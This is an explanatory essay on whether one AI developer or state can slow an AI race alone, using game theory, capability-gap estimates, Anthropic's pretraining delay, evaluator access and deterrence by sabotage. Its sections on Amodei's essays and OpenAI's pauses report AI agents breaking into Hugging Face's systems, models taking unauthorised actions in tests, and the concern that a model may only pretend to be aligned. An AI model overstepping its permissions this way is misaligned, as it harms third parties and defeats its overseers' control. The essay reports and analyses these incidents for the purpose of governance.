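# Slowing an AI race alone, and whether a threat of sabotage between rivals can be stable

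## Why AI developers and states race, and what one of them can change

In an AI race, companies or states develop artificial intelligence faster, or less carefully, than they would if no rival were close. Many people in the current race would prefer a slower one. In 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition urging the US government to back an international framework for slowing AI development. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, signatories from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta also said that no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure".

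An international agreement is the obvious way to slow an AI race, but it may come late or never. Two other responses don't require one. One developer or government can hold back by itself (a unilateral measure) and hope that this lowers the pressure on the rest. Or rivals can hold back because each could disable the other's AI project, a standoff known as threat-of-sabotage deterrence. Whether either response can work depends on why the rivals race.

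Companies race largely for commercial reasons. The leading developers could in theory slow down at any time, according to *The problem with slowing down AI*, an Associated Press report in The Times of Israel. But competition has driven much of their progress, Anthropic and OpenAI are heading for potentially record stock-market listings (OpenAI has postponed its own until after 2026), and the White House does not want to lose its edge over China. States also fear a military disadvantage. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit, Barnett and Scher (2025) warn that AI progress could give one country a decisive advantage over the others.

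Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, strengthens both fears. If each generation speeds up work on the next, a lead of a few months might grow. Axios reports that Anthropic called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism in June 2026 and warned that AI systems might soon be able to develop the next generation of AI with little real human supervision.

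### How close the rivals are

Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three developers at the American frontier (the most capable models of the day) and a changing group of dozens in China. The American leaders are close together. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) combines nine tests of coding, science, office work and general knowledge into one index. In late October 2026, Anthropic's best model scored 58 on this index, OpenAI's 57 and Google's 50, while the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 46. A month later, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gave scores of 65 for Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for the Kimi model.

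Those figures are in points, but the research organisation Epoch AI has a scale that can be roughly converted into months. The top score on its Capabilities Index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Epoch AI's figures for the end of 2025 put Google's best model at 154, OpenAI's at 152 and Anthropic's at 150. At that rate, the four-point gap between Google and Anthropic is about three and a half months of progress, but the error ranges overlap, so even the order is uncertain.

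Chinese models trail by more. Epoch AI found that they have lagged the United States by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Estimates for 2026 vary. DeepSeek's own technical report put its V4-Pro model three to six months behind, according to aicentral's *A week of new models*. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model and put it about eight months behind, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*.

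Both bodies had an interest in the answer. But Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* describes a finding by Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment that could explain much of the difference. He found that Chinese models were four to six months behind on tests with published questions and eight to ten months behind on tests with secret ones. A developer can fit a model to published questions, perhaps without meaning to. In October, Artificial Analysis changed several of its tests and moved 60% of its index to private questions or held-out answers. After the change, the best open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download, though Moonshot had yet to release Kimi's) was 12 points behind the leader instead of 3. The new tests also cover different subjects, so secrecy may not explain the whole increase.

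Press reports give much smaller gaps. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* reports that Stanford's 2026 AI Index declared the gap "effectively closed", with the top American model 2.7% ahead in March. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* cites a Bloomberg Intelligence comparison in which DeepSeek scored 81.1 on the LiveBench benchmark and Anthropic scored 83.4. These gaps are differences in test scores. When the best models already answer most of a test correctly, many months of progress can raise a score by only two points, so the estimates in months are better evidence about a lead.

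Hacking is one of the AI abilities that states worry about most. The UK's AI Security Institute found two Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Barry's analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, gives a lag of six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai. The overall gap may now be widening. Tom's Hardware projects a lag of up to nine months, which nobody has yet measured, because Washington has tightened the rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies elsewhere in Asia and American developers have made it harder to train rival models on their models' outputs.

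Even a careful estimate of the gap in months is somewhat imprecise. As scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, models arrive in steps, so the estimate depends on whether one compares the lagging model with the next frontier model above it, the next one below it, or a line fitted through them all. Epoch AI reports that open-weight models have trailed closed ones by 8 index points since January 2026, and by four months. At 14 points a year, though, 8 points would be nearly seven months.

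All these figures measure how long ago the leader reached the rival's current capability. But for someone deciding whether to slow down, the lead that matters is how long the rival will take to reach the leader's present capability. The two times are equal only if the rival advances as fast as the leader did, and neither can be determined from public models alone when developers keep stronger ones in-house.

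### Two games

Game theory offers a simple way to analyze what one side's restraint can achieve. Two developers, A and B, each choose between restraint and racing. Each cell in the tables below lists A's payoff first and B's second. Higher payoffs are better, and the numbers are only illustrative.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each side does best by racing while the other holds back:

| | B restrains | B races |
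|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If A holds back, B gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If A races, B gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. B therefore does better by racing whatever A does. The same is true for A, so both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back.

The stag hunt, or assurance game, takes its name from Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, while any one of them can run off after a hare. It differs from the prisoner's dilemma here in a single number. Racing alone now brings 2 instead of 4:

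| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

B now prefers restraint if A restrains itself (3 against 2) and racing if A races (1 against 0), so its choice depends on how likely it thinks A is to show restraint. If B gives this a probability of *p*, the expected value to B of restraint is 3*p*, and that of racing is 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Restraint is better for B when *p* is greater than one half.

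Suppose B thinks there is a 40% chance that A will hold back. Restraint is then worth 1.2 to B and racing is worth 1.4, so B races, although it would prefer that both hold back. If A takes a visible step, such as a long delay to a training run, and B's estimate rises to 70%, restraint is worth 2.1 and racing is worth 1.7. B then holds back, and A gets 3 instead of 1. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same rise to 70% makes restraint worth 2.1 to B and racing worth 3.1, so B still races and A gets 0. B would race even if it were certain that A would hold back, because racing would be worth 4 and restraint 3.

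In the prisoner's dilemma, a step that changes the payoffs can work. If A can lower B's payoff from racing by 2 points, whether or not A races, B's 4 becomes 2 and its 1 becomes −1, and restraint is B's better choice in both columns. A weaker step that only cuts B's payoff for racing alone from 4 to 2 gives B the payoffs of the stag hunt. B may then restrain itself, but it still needs to believe that A will too.

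Repetition changes the payoffs too. Suppose the prisoner's dilemma is repeated, and each side answers a betrayal by racing in every later round. B then gets 4 now and 1 in each later round if it races, or 3 in every round if both sides hold back. Restraint is at least as good for B as racing if B values each round at least a third as much as the one before. But an AI race may end permanently when one side reaches superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. In that case, there is no later round in which to answer a betrayal.

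Axios calls the companies' position a "classic prisoner's dilemma" because all might be safer slowing down together, while anyone who slows alone risks defeat. That description fits the stag hunt equally well, since in both games joint restraint beats a joint race and restraint alone is the worst result. The games differ in how much a side gains by racing while its rival holds back, and people disagree about the size of that gain. Those who expect the winner to gain lasting military dominance will rate it high, while those who agree with Barnett and Scher that hurried development is likely to end in human extinction will rate it very low, since the winner dies too. A and B may also rate it differently, so one can have the payoffs of a stag hunt while the other has those of a prisoner's dilemma.

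The measured gaps matter because a developer with a larger lead loses less if it restrains and its rivals don't. Waiting a month would use up a three-week lead but only part of a seven-month one. In the stag hunt, if a comfortable lead raises A's payoff from restraining alone from 0 to 0.5, A needs only a one-in-three chance that B will restrain, down from one in two, for restraint to be as good a choice as racing.

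The number of rivals also matters, and Gul's dozens of Chinese developers weaken the case for restraint. Suppose a single racer is enough to spoil the result, and each rival independently restrains itself with a probability of 90%. The chance that all of them do so is 53% with six rivals, just above the threshold of one half, and 48% with seven.

### The security dilemma and two kinds of deterrence

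A developer or state may race out of fear, as in a stag hunt, or for the prize, as in a prisoner's dilemma, and the two look the same from outside. This ambiguity is the root of the security dilemma, in which steps that make one state safer make others less safe. The others respond in kind, and all of them can end up less secure even though none meant to attack. A government that speeds up its AI programme to avoid being overtaken gives its rival the same reason to speed up. American chip controls may be an example. The United States meant them to slow Chinese AI, but DeepSeek is now moving to Huawei's chips, which leaves the United States with less leverage over it.

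Reassuring rivals is one way to end a race. A bare promise to slow down does little, since a developer that meant to race would promise the same. A costly signal, an act too burdensome for an insincere developer to copy, is stronger evidence of its intentions, and in the stag hunt that can be enough to persuade a rival to slow down too.

Deterrence instead works on the payoffs, by persuading a rival that an act isn't worth it. In deterrence by denial, the rival holds back because it expects the act to fail, for example because its training run would be corrupted so that the model never works. In deterrence by punishment, it holds back because it expects the consequences to outweigh the gains even if the act succeeds, for example because its trade would be cut off in response to the run.

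The prisoner's dilemma shows how denial and punishment differ. Suppose A restrains its own development but can still act against B's. Under denial, B's project fails with probability *q*, and failure leaves B with 2, which is the 3 it would have had from joint restraint minus 1 for the wasted effort. Racing is then worth 4 − 2*q* to B, which is less than 3 only when the chance of failure exceeds one half. Under punishment, B keeps its gains but suffers a penalty of 4 with probability *q*. Racing is then worth 4 − 4*q*, which is less than 3 when the chance of the penalty exceeds one quarter. A heavy penalty can deter B even if it is unlikely to be carried out, whereas denial depends on the sabotage working. Both depend on B's own estimate of *q*, so a threat will not deter B if B does not know about it or does not believe it.

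### Where restraint and sabotage meet

Barnett and Scher link unilateral restraint and threats of sabotage in a single entry of their agenda, although one may seem conciliatory and the other hostile. In a section on how to make a US national AI project safer, they ask what could reduce racing between nations, and list verification and trust-building measures such as joint safety research. They then ask, "What unilateral mechanisms could reduce racing?" They give no examples and only refer the reader to another part of the agenda, on making a "Threat of Sabotage" regime more stable.

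A state doesn't need a rival's consent to delay its own AI project or to build the means to disable the rival's. A delay mainly changes what the rival expects, while a threat of sabotage mainly changes what the rival stands to gain. Barnett and Scher prefer an internationally agreed halt to a regime of such threats. They describe the regime as similar to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in March 2025. They think its stability depends on how well states can see each other's projects, whether they can sabotage them, and how quickly a project could secretly reach a forbidden capability.

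## What one developer can do alone

A developer that wants to hold back without an agreement has two options, which Joe Carlsmith calls "burning a lead" and "dropping out of the race" in a 2026 essay on slowing AI for safety. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in his own name. A developer that is far enough ahead can burn its lead by slowing down and spending the time on safety without falling behind. A developer drops out when it slows or stops even though others will pass it, perhaps because continuing looks too dangerous, because it refuses to be the one that causes a catastrophe, or because it hopes to ease the pressure on the others.

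A cautious developer can use its lead to slow down, or drop out of the race, without waiting for others to agree. Neither requires an authority with power over everyone's AI, and the creation of such an authority is one of Carlsmith's main worries about slowing down together. But a developer can slow down only while its lead lasts, which may not be long if all the others are rushing. If it drops out, the developers that stay in still pose a danger, although it can do safety research for them to use.

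Restraint by one company therefore does the most good if it changes what the others do. Carlsmith thinks this is possible because the race may not be a prisoner's dilemma. In his example, a country expects a 50% chance of extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. Suppose the country values extinction at 0 and a world it shapes itself at 1. Rushing while the rival holds back is then worth 0.5. Joint restraint gives a 90% chance of survival, in a world that Carlsmith places somewhere between the one the country would shape and the one its rival would. If that world's value is halfway between the two, joint restraint is better than rushing alone as long as the country values the rival's world at more than 0.11.

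A government is therefore in a prisoner's dilemma if it thinks losing the race is barely better than extinction, while most others are in a stag hunt. Two American companies would presumably rate losing to each other above 0.11, although they also race for profit, which the example leaves out. Carlsmith warns that pessimism can be self-fulfilling in a stag hunt, because a side that expects its rival to race has good reason to race too.

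### Spending part of a lead

Anthropic offers the most detailed recent example of a company slowing itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that developers must improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. Second, in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, an AI company that had nothing to do with their task. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

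He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. Researchers can learn much more from today's models, and he believes an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk. His plan had three steps: outside evaluators inside each company, coordination among companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

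By the end of November, Anthropic had gone further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejected a full stop as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But he listed several measures that Anthropic had taken without waiting for anyone else.

The largest step is to delay pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment (how reliably the model behaves as its developers intend). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", because only a few months usually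 separate the leading American companies, and their lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six to 12 months.

At 14 points a year on Epoch AI's scale, a six-week delay loses roughly 1.6 points of progress. That is slightly less than the two points that separated each of the three American leaders from the next at the end of 2025. The loss may be larger now. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic from the inside between August and October 2026. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. At double speed, a six-week delay loses as much progress as a three-month delay used to.

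In October, Artificial Analysis scored Anthropic's best model one point above OpenAI's and eight above Google's. So the delay could use up Anthropic's whole lead over OpenAI but only part of its lead over Google and the Chinese developers. In Carlsmith's terms, Anthropic may be burning a lead over most of its rivals and risking second place to one. But a thief who copied the weights would catch up at once, so six weeks spent preventing theft could preserve a lead of many months.

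Much of Anthropic's work went on during the delay. Smaller research projects continued, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*, and on November 9 the company announced two new models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Archimedes, a reader of StanislavKrym's post, wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining a set of models and would have spent these weeks on later stages of training anyway. If so, the delay sets Anthropic back by much less than six weeks.

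Outsiders cannot easily verify the delay. Tech Trenches, a sceptical newsletter, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining begins. Anthropic also judges for itself when the security and alignment work is good enough, and says it will extend the delay if it is not satisfied in January.

Tech Trenches offers a reply to this objection. In its share-offering prospectus, filed on October 26, five weeks before the essay, Anthropic had already told investors that it had "recently" delayed pretraining a new model "for more than a month" to protect its weights. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic delayed something. The disclosure makes it very unlikely that Amodei invented the delay for his essay, but it cannot show that the model would otherwise have been ready in November. Anthropic's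 employees would know, and another reader, Jacob Young, expects that one of them would speak out if the delay were a cover for racing ahead.

Anthropic also held some finished models back from general release because they had not met its standards for more capable systems, and it limited even internal use of one of them while testing continued. This costs revenue, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei on "costly delays". But a model that customers cannot use can still help Anthropic's researchers build its successor, so holding back a release slows the race less than delaying a training run. Outsiders can see that a model has not been released but not how good it is, and a rival that assumes it is very capable may race harder.

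Anthropic has held models back before. It finished the first Claude in the summer of 2022, but Amodei kept it for more testing, partly to avoid setting off a race. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later, and the race began anyway. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* estimates that holding Claude back cost the company billions of dollars; Amodei told the magazine he suspected the decision was right but "not totally clear-cut". In February 2025 Anthropic spent almost a week checking whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet could help someone make biological weapons, and Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025) reports that Amodei found even this delay painful. In 2026 Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei later wrote that this had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

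The ChatGPT case shows that holding back a release may gain little time, because one company can postpone a race for customers only until another has something to sell. Mythos is a better example of using a lead well, because four months is long enough for serious testing and Anthropic was still ahead afterwards.

Another of Anthropic's measures addresses recursive self-improvement by requiring the company to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research meant to make later models more capable. This gives its researchers time to study the model. During the wait, Anthropic may use the model for security and safety work once it has judged it safe for internal use, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Amodei describes the wait as an experiment and wants a law requiring every frontier developer to wait about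 60 to 90 days.

How much work Anthropic would lose during such a wait depends on how much better the new model is at research than the old one, which stays in use. If the new model made research 20% faster, a 14-day wait would lose just under three days of work at the old model's pace, and a 90-day wait would lose 18. If it doubled the speed of research, the losses would be 14 and 90 days. Anthropic would therefore lose little by waiting while each model is a modest improvement on the last, and would lose the most when self-improvement is fastest, which is when slowing down would be most useful.

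It is harder to check than a training date because Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier and which experiments count as safety research. Safety research also overlaps with capabilities research. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful. Amodei says that an outside evaluator could judge which work counts as safety research. Tech Trenches complains that he does not say who will check the 14 days, or whether anyone will publish a log of the jobs that used the new model.

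Anthropic has also reassigned staff, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Dozens of technical employees have moved to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and more than 100 others are following, including some senior technical leaders. Skilled people are scarce, so this is a real sacrifice. How much it slows the company depends on how many researchers remain in model development and how much of the work AI can take over. By Anthropic's own index, Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February.

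The new assignments also serve Anthropic's business. According to Mathur, Anthropic has repaired over 18,000 security problems on its own networks and now keeps its most sensitive models on restricted computing clusters. Any company with valuable secrets might want to do the same. A rival could not tell from the outside whether moving these people has slowed Anthropic's research or only protected it.

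### Setting a practice that rivals copy

A company can influence its rivals without slowing down if it makes careful conduct an advantage in the market. Amodei calls this a "race to the top". He says many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice, "almost without fail". Customers and the press can have a similar effect.

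Losing researchers and customers lowers a careless company's payoff from racing, perhaps by enough to turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt.

Amodei gives no figures for the effect, and he has an interest in believing in it, but there is some outside evidence. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised not to release models above certain capability levels without matching safeguards, and TIME notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind later issued similar policies. Governments were also pressing for such policies, so Anthropic's example may have been only part of the reason. Rivals can also copy a weakened commitment, and in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause if its safeguards fell short.

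Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the recruiting effect but suspects that some candidates praise a practice only to seem a good fit. His larger objection is that Anthropic must stay near the front to set an example, which draws others into the race for superintelligence as well as the race to the top. He considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate", so he doesn't think the example justifies the added racing. Amodei partly agrees, writing that a leading company does more to raise others' standards but also speeds up the field. He adds in a footnote that a company that isn't leading can still have some effect, which Mowshowitz takes as a reason not to lead.

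Anthropic is now trying to spread the use of outside evaluators. In October it gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The access excludes customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of its models. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and company practices. It can demand redactions in narrow categories defined in advance, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

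Evaluators in the lower two of Anthropic's three tiers have less freedom. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval.

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), the company expects evaluators to know enough to notice when a test goes wrong, for example because a model is only pretending to be aligned. They must also be independent of the company, see how it trains and safeguards its models, and be free to publish. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that METR keeps the team apart even from colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

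Evaluators matter to a race because they could make other kinds of restraint visible. They take some staff time and create a risk of leaks and embarrassing findings, but they don't slow development by themselves, because every training run goes ahead. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei's claim that evaluators can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it describes. Someone with access to internal plans and computing records could say whether Anthropic moved its training run, or whether a new model stayed out of capabilities research for 14 days.

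Anthropic chose METR itself, whereas regulators choose a bank's examiners. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says that six people cannot audit a frontier developer and will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents, though he would still rather have them than not.

METR's first findings support both sides. It published the estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Outsiders could not have worked that out for themselves, and it was awkward for a company that was asking everyone to slow down. But Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. A rival that wants to know whether Anthropic is holding back must therefore trust METR's judgement without seeing much of the material behind it.

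### Showing that a precaution is affordable

Rivals may also avoid a precaution because they think it would ruin them. A company that takes the precaution and does well gives them evidence that it might not. Amodei seems to have this in mind in a post reproduced in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), where he describes Anthropic's steps "in the hope that they'll be useful to others".

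Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the second essay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The rise is weak evidence that investors like caution, for at least three reasons. The index provider MSCI was adding the shares to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy. The essay also revealed that Anthropic was replacing outside software with programs written with Claude's help, and Mynavi News reports that shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell on this news. And anyone who had read the prospectus already knew about the delay.

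The share offering itself is better evidence. Anthropic told investors in the prospectus that it had delayed a training run and that safety measures could cost it revenue and slow its progress relative to competitors. It then raised $81 billion, the largest initial public offering on record. At least one leading developer could therefore disclose a delay of more than a month and still raise all the money it wanted. A smaller company without a lead might not be able to do the same.

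However, a step that requires little sacrifice is a weak signal. If a six-week delay turns out to set Anthropic back very little, other companies have less reason to fear such a delay, but they also learn less about Anthropic's intentions. The measures that are easiest to copy are therefore the weakest evidence of whether a company would hold back when it was close to winning.

### OpenAI's pauses

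OpenAI also slowed down, but mainly in response to a security breach. In August 2026 it paused some training for two weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal test (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). It tightened control with new monitoring tools, which alert its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity and stop the model automatically if nobody resolves the alert in that time.

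On September 28 OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its researchers had raised safety concerns, and the company said it had to weigh the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. No disaster forced the decision, but OpenAI was responding to a fault in one model, which a company can do without wanting to slow its rivals.

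Nolan reports that Anthropic had earlier stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents disclosed in late July. In one of them, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Amodei says the November pretraining delay was different because no incident or credible concern about one had caused it. The difference is smaller than that suggests, because his September essay cites the summer's incidents as a reason for slowing down, and the November delay is meant to end once Anthropic is satisfied with its own safeguards.

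The reason a company stops still matters to its rivals. A company that stops after an accident may only be protecting itself, and will probably return to full speed once it has repaired the fault. Stopping without an accident gives rivals some evidence that the company would do so again. But a delay of a given length sets a company back by the same amount whatever the reason. Another reader of StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley, thinks that safety problems delayed OpenAI, Anthropic's closest rival, in the autumn for about as long as Anthropic chose to wait. If he is right, neither company gained much on the other.

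Some people at OpenAI want developers to slow down without waiting for an accident. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, believes that no developer has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer (quoted in Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*). He hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has shared safety standards. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of case-by-case decisions.

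### Promises that depend on a rival

A company that fears losing ground can promise to slow down only if others do. Suppose A, in the prisoner's dilemma, promises to hold back exactly when B does. B then gets 3 if it holds back and 1 if it races, because A will race too. B therefore does better by holding back, although it would have raced if A had held back unconditionally. A gets at least 1 and avoids the 0 it would get by holding back alone.

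This works only if A can see what B is doing and respond in time. If B could race in secret for long enough to win, it would still get its payoff of 4. If a promise requires every rival to join, a single refusal cancels it. Anthropic's first pledge to slow down, in June 2026, applied only if every rival did the same, and Tech Trenches dismissed it as one Anthropic would never have to keep. A promise tied to the two or three closest competitors would be easier to trigger, but more dangerous to keep if a company outside the group were catching up.

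*Coordinated Pausing* (2023), from the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and promise to pause if one fails. The developer of the failed model would pause certain research and inform the others, who would pause related work too. They would all resume only after taking adequate precautions. A developer that found a danger in its own model would lose little by admitting it, because its rivals would pause as well.

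One company can offer such terms but cannot put them into practice alone. Rivals that agree to hold back may also face difficulties under competition law, which generally restricts agreements to limit development. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. His pledge on evaluators avoided this problem because it did not depend on anyone else. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, nevertheless promised to match it, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

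In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project that came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did. The charter defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI would work out the details in case-by-case agreements, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within the next two years.

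This "stop and assist" clause addresses the leader's fear of being overtaken, which Anthropic's measures do not. A company close to success could take more time over safety if it knew that its nearest rival would stop and help. OpenAI would have to give up the prize when it was within reach, so keeping the promise would be an exceptionally strong signal.

But the wording lets OpenAI decide whether a rival is safety-conscious and whether it is likely to succeed within two years. The clause also does not require the winning project to slow down. It could even speed up the earlier part of the race, if several developers each hoped to become the one the others would assist.

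OpenAI was still publishing the charter in 2025, but it is doubtful that the clause has any force in late 2026. Anthropic slightly led OpenAI on Artificial Analysis's index in October, calls itself safety-focused and says that AI may soon be able to build its own successors. That is at least close to the situation the clause describes, yet OpenAI is still competing. OpenAI may believe that Anthropic is not close enough to success or not careful enough, and the charter's wording would allow it to continue for either reason.

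## What one government can do alone

Unlike a company, a government can slow every AI developer in its territory at once and decide how its armed forces use the resulting systems. Control over military use matters because a rival state may fear what the owner of a powerful AI system would do with it more than the system itself.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use AI to threaten their survival, which the paper calls "trampling". The United States would continue to develop AI and might even gain a decisive strategic advantage, the ability to get its way in every area of power indefinitely. It would give up only the option of using that advantage to threaten another state's survival.

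Without such reassurance, an adversary that expected the United States to dominate it might attack first, while it still could, even at the risk of nuclear war. Patell and Guest are not sure that a decisive advantage is possible, but a rival's fear of one could be enough to start a war. That war would badly harm the United States even if it won, so they think restraint serves American interests.

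### How much reassurance is enough

The case for restraint is strongest when the rival is unsure what will happen. Its fear depends on whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States is on course to get one, and whether the United States would use it to trample others. Suppose the rival puts these probabilities at 80%, 80% and 60%. Multiplying them gives about a 38% chance of trampling. If the rival would lose 100 from trampling and 30 from a war now, waiting has an expected loss of 38, so the rival does better by attacking.

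If American measures lower the last probability from 60% to 40%, the expected loss from waiting falls to 26, and the rival does better by waiting. These numbers are only illustrative, but partial reassurance can be enough. It can also be temporary, because a rival that expects to catch up in a few years only has to trust the United States until then.

### Which costs would convince a rival

A government could try to prove its intentions by making a visible sacrifice. Patell and Guest think this is unusually hard with powerful AI. The gains from domination could outweigh any sacrifice a government would accept today. Intentions can also change. New leaders take office, and great power may change the people who hold it, so a rival that trusts a government now may still fear what it will do later.

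A game-theoretic model shows why a sacrifice is not enough to prove restraint. Suppose a preventive war would do 30 units of harm to the United States, and domination would be worth 50 units to an aggressive American government and nothing to a restrained one. The rival will attack unless it sees the sacrifice. A restrained government will accept a sacrifice of up to 30 to avoid the war. An aggressive one will accept up to 80, because it avoids the war and can then dominate. An aggressive government would make any sacrifice that a restrained one would, so the rival can't tell from the sacrifice which kind of government it faces. Spreading the sacrifice over later years doesn't help.

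Delaying AI development is a partial exception. Spending money does not reduce the prize, but a government that gives up some of its lead also becomes less likely to win it.

A penalty that falls only on a government that breaks its word can make even an aggressive government keep a public promise. In the same example, the penalty would have to be at least 50. The rival still cannot tell which kind of government it faces, but it no longer needs to know. It is hard to find a large enough penalty. The usual one is a damaged reputation, and Patell and Guest doubt it would be enough. American voters might not punish a leader who broke a promise to an adversary and won, and a country that dominated the world would have little to fear from other countries' opinions.

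### Measures that could start soon

Patell and Guest propose a package of diplomacy, rules for AI models and changes to American institutions. They expect each measure to be inadequate alone but think that several together might be credible. The measures differ in what a suspicious rival could observe and in how easily a later government could reverse them:

| Measure | What a rival could observe | How a later government could reverse it |
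|---|---|---|
| Pledges to respect other states' sovereignty | The words, and whether officials keep repeating them | By breaking them, at some cost to its reputation |
| Officials with a record of restraint | Their past statements and decisions, but not how great power would change them | By replacing them |
| More oversight of secret weapons programmes | The new policy, but not the programmes | By changing the policy, or the law if Congress had acted |
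| A duty to consult Congress before a first strike | The law and the debate over it | By repealing it or reading it narrowly |

A law is the hardest of these to reverse, but its wording could leave gaps. The War Powers Consultation Act, a 2014 bill, covered only combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or were expected by the president to last, more than a week. A first strike with AI-derived weapons might involve no soldiers and end within hours. Covert action is another gap, because a president can limit advance notice to eight senior members of Congress in extraordinary circumstances. New rules for secret weapons could also backfire if a rival took them as a sign that such weapons were nearly ready.

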